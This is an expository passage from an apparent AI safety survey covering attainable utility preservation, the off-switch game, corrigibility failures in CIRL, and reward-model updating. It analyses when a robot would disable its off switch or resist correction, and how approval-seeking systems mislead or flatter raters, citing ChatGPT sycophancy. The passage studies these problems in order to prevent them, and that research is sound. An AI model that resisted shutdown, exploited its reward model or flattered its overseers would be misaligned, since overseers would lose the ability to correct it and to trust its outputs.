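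$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Random goals can help because the same events affect many goals. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs it, probably including whatever the designers forgot to mention. In the small grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tested the method, five random reward functions were enough.

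An AUP agent that could predict the effects of its actions passed all five tests. It avoided wedging a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own good work and interfering with a moving pallet. An ordinary agent failed the first three. Relative reachability, measured against a baseline in which the agent never acts, failed the tests about the off switch and undoing good work.

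AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that stays on can pursue more goals than one that has been switched off. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes. An AUP agent that looked only one step ahead still disabled the off switch. Unless the agent forecasts the shutdown, disabling the switch now looks almost the same as waiting and disabling it a step later. In an example from Turner and colleagues, failing to forecast the shutdown reduces the penalty for disabling the switch from 250 to 1 at their usual discount rate.

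### Impact penalties in a larger game

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life. The proxy rewarded the agent for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The designers also wanted the agent to leave green patterns alone, but the proxy didn't include this. AUP used a single extra reward function, which a network had learned from random exploration. The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the proxy alone.

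| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | Higher than PPO's | 28% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

These results are encouraging because the extra reward function contained no information about green cells. But in the second and third tasks, agents with a crude penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents, although they earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changed by itself, an agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

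When the penalty strength $\lambda$ was high, the AUP agent stopped moving altogether. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that adjusts during operation, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows other scoring functions in place of the $Q_i$.

Even a perfect measure of lost options wouldn't necessarily protect the things people care about now. In the two-attribute example, suppose that the robot can move freely back and forth along the edge. At (0.693, −10) it can still return to (0, 0), so every state is as reachable as before. Relative reachability without discounting would impose no penalty, even though true utility has fallen to −9.3. (With discounting, the penalty would reflect how long the return takes.)

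The best state can still be reached if someone notices the problem and changes the proxy. Turner and colleagues intend AUP to work this way. They describe design as a repeated game in which people correct the reward function after seeing mistakes, and the agent is meant to keep those mistakes correctable.

### Whether the agent will accept correction

The procedure in Proposition 4 depends on people being able to change the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress. A robot that simply maximizes $s_1$ has a reason to prevent such changes. If the designers stop it at (0, 0), its proxy score stays at zero, but if it keeps going, the score can approach 0.693.

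*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with correction despite incentives to resist it. Such a system should also do useful work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for a system that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and that pursues its goals effectively the rest of the time.

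Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for conditions under which a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to get the best result for a person, but it doesn't know the value of its plan to her, $U$. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero, carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

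If she always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the plan only when $U$ is negative, and stopping then serves the robot's objective. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether $U$ is positive or negative.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10, and the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

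| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot waits only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong about the plan. At 95% confidence, it would disable the switch to avoid the risk of an unnecessary shutdown. Disabling the switch is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

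They also give a formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets a plan worth $U$ go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on the plan's real value. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow that value. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random.

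Designers could try to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, so that it always waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options, because it can no longer tell which plan to propose.

Later work extends the game beyond these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The second row of the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

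### When the robot is uncertain about the wrong things

The uncertainty also has to cover the mistake that the designers actually made. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error in the possible reward functions can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.)

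Suppose the robot in the two-attribute example is unsure whether the designers value $s_1$ a little or a lot, but none of its hypotheses include $s_2$. At (0, 0), a designer reaches for the switch. Under every hypothesis, raising $s_1$ further is good for her, so the robot concludes that she is making a mistake. It is in the same position as the robot in the last row of the table, even though it is uncertain about its objective.

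Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience might depend on one small, verified module working correctly rather than on an entire set of beliefs about human values being accurate. AUP is also less exposed to this objection because it doesn't infer what people want. It relies on an accurate forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and a penalty strong enough to outweigh the reward for resisting.

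A robot with good hypotheses may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, use them to find out what the person wants and then decide for itself.

### Updating the reward model while the policy trains

For language models, correction usually means changing the reward model. Wang and colleagues survey methods that keep updating the evaluator during training. Some run DPO in rounds, with new comparisons each time. Another uses a language model to judge answers sampled from the current policy.

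Fresh samples help because optimization makes the reward model's errors common. Checking 100,000 answers from the reference policy would probably miss the one-in-a-million worthless answer from the earlier example. Once training has raised that answer's frequency to one half, checking ten answers will reveal it 99.9% of the time. The designers can then correct the reward model and continue training.

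During training, these bad answers may reach only the people or models that rate them, so letting the fault appear before fixing it does little harm. An agent that acts in the real world can do lasting damage between updates. The speed limit in Proposition 4 addresses this problem.

Updating helps only if the new judgments contain information that the old reward model lacked. In self-rewarding systems, the same model writes the answers and judges them. Wang and colleagues cite work in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, so the system still needed human preference data. They warn that without such data, a policy and its evaluator can converge on the same blind spots. A method called APO instead trains the policy and reward model against each other, using the answers with which the current policy exploits the reward model to retrain it. This doesn't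 require new human labels at every step, but the reward model can't correct mistakes in its original labels.

### Feedback that is wrong or that the system has shaped

Occasional human mistakes needn't do much harm when people keep checking. At (−1, 0.49), $s_1$ is more than four times as sensitive as $s_2$, so the designers would have to misjudge badly to choose the wrong proxy. At (−0.1, 0.09), the ratio is only 1.2, so mistakes are much easier to make, but a short move in the wrong direction does little harm there, and the next check can reverse it.

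Checking more often doesn't help with a lasting bias, because each check repeats the same error. Suppose the designers always think $s_2$ is $k$ times less sensitive than it is. They will keep $s_1$ as the proxy until the two sensitivities look equal, so they lose as much as they would by fully optimizing a proxy that overweights $s_1$ by a factor of $k$. If $k$ is above about 4.4, they end up worse off than when they started.

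The system itself can cause such a bias. In the off-switch game, the robot has no reason to mislead the person about its plan. If a misleading description made her approve every plan, the value of waiting in the first row of the table would fall from 6 to 2, because the robot would no longer learn anything from her decision. But a system whose proxy is human approval gains from any misleading description that wins approval. ChatGPT was flattering the same users who rated its answers, so more thumbs-up ratings from them could have reinforced the problem. OpenAI's expert testers had at least noticed that something felt off, and their impressions didn't depend on the ratings the model had learned to win.
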